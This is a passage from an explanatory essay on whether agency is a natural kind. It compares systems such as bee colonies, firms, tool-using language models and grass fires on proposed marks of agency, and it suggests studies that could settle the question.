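Other researchers no longer look for a single measure. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish autonomy (regenerating one's own working parts), goal-directedness (maintaining the conditions for survival), agency (using anticipation to change how one interacts with the environment) and open-endedness (creating new kinds of action and new norms). They propose a profile of measurements covering all four, and deny that the four are successive levels. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise scores each element of agency separately.

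### What evidence would favour each side?

Researchers could use separate measurements to test whether agency is the kind of cluster Boyd described. The table gives rough judgments for three of the proposed marks.

| System | Sustains itself in its usual surroundings | Adapts if its actions have new effects | Much easier to predict from goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes | Yes |
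| Firm | Yes, while it has customers | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | Mostly over generations | Yes |
| Language model that uses tools | No | Yes, if it learns of the change | Yes |
| Chess network with fixed weights | No | No | Yes |
| Grass fire | Yes, while it has fuel | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | Hardly |

In these cases self-maintenance can occur separately from the other two marks, since fires maintain themselves without having goals and some machines have goals but don't maintain themselves. Mann, in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*, finds a similar separation within biology, where the individuals that count as agents are not always organisms. Everything in the table that adapts is also easier to predict from goals, so those two marks may tend to occur together. But seven hand-picked examples are weak evidence. A proper study would choose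 its systems before measuring them and would include many that nobody calls agents. If it covered only organisms, their common ancestry could explain why the marks occur together.

The definitions must not settle the answer in advance either. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) contrasts permissive accounts, which start from behaviour, with enactivist ones, which base agency on the biological organisation of living things. On the enactivist view, a machine without that organisation could not count as an agent, however it behaved.

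Even if the marks do occur together, Boyd's account also requires a mechanism. Candidates include natural selection for organisms, competition for firms and training for machines. These might be versions of one process that removes whatever performs badly. Or "agency" might be like "jade", a name people gave to two different minerals because they look alike. If a model of how animals respond to blocked routes also predicts what firms and machines do when their plans fail, that favours a single kind. If each group needs its own model, "agent" is probably a label for several kinds.

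Researchers could test the view that agency is a description observers find useful by giving forecasters increasing detail about a system's mechanism, along with the computing power to use it. If attributing goals to the system stopped improving their predictions early on, it would be a shortcut for observers who lack information. If equally successful forecasters kept attributing different goals to the same system, as Brown and Jones do with Ella, that would also be evidence against agency being a natural kind.

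The best evidence for a natural kind would come from learners that have never seen a human description of an agent. Researchers could train networks to predict simulated worlds in which some objects drift, some roll and some seek targets, then show them target-seekers with new shapes and new goals. If networks of different designs represented the new target-seekers as similar to the old ones, the category would depend less on how people talk about agents. The networks might instead agree only in the weaker sense that Eisenstat describes, where each network's categories can be translated into another's but no two networks count exactly the same things as agents.
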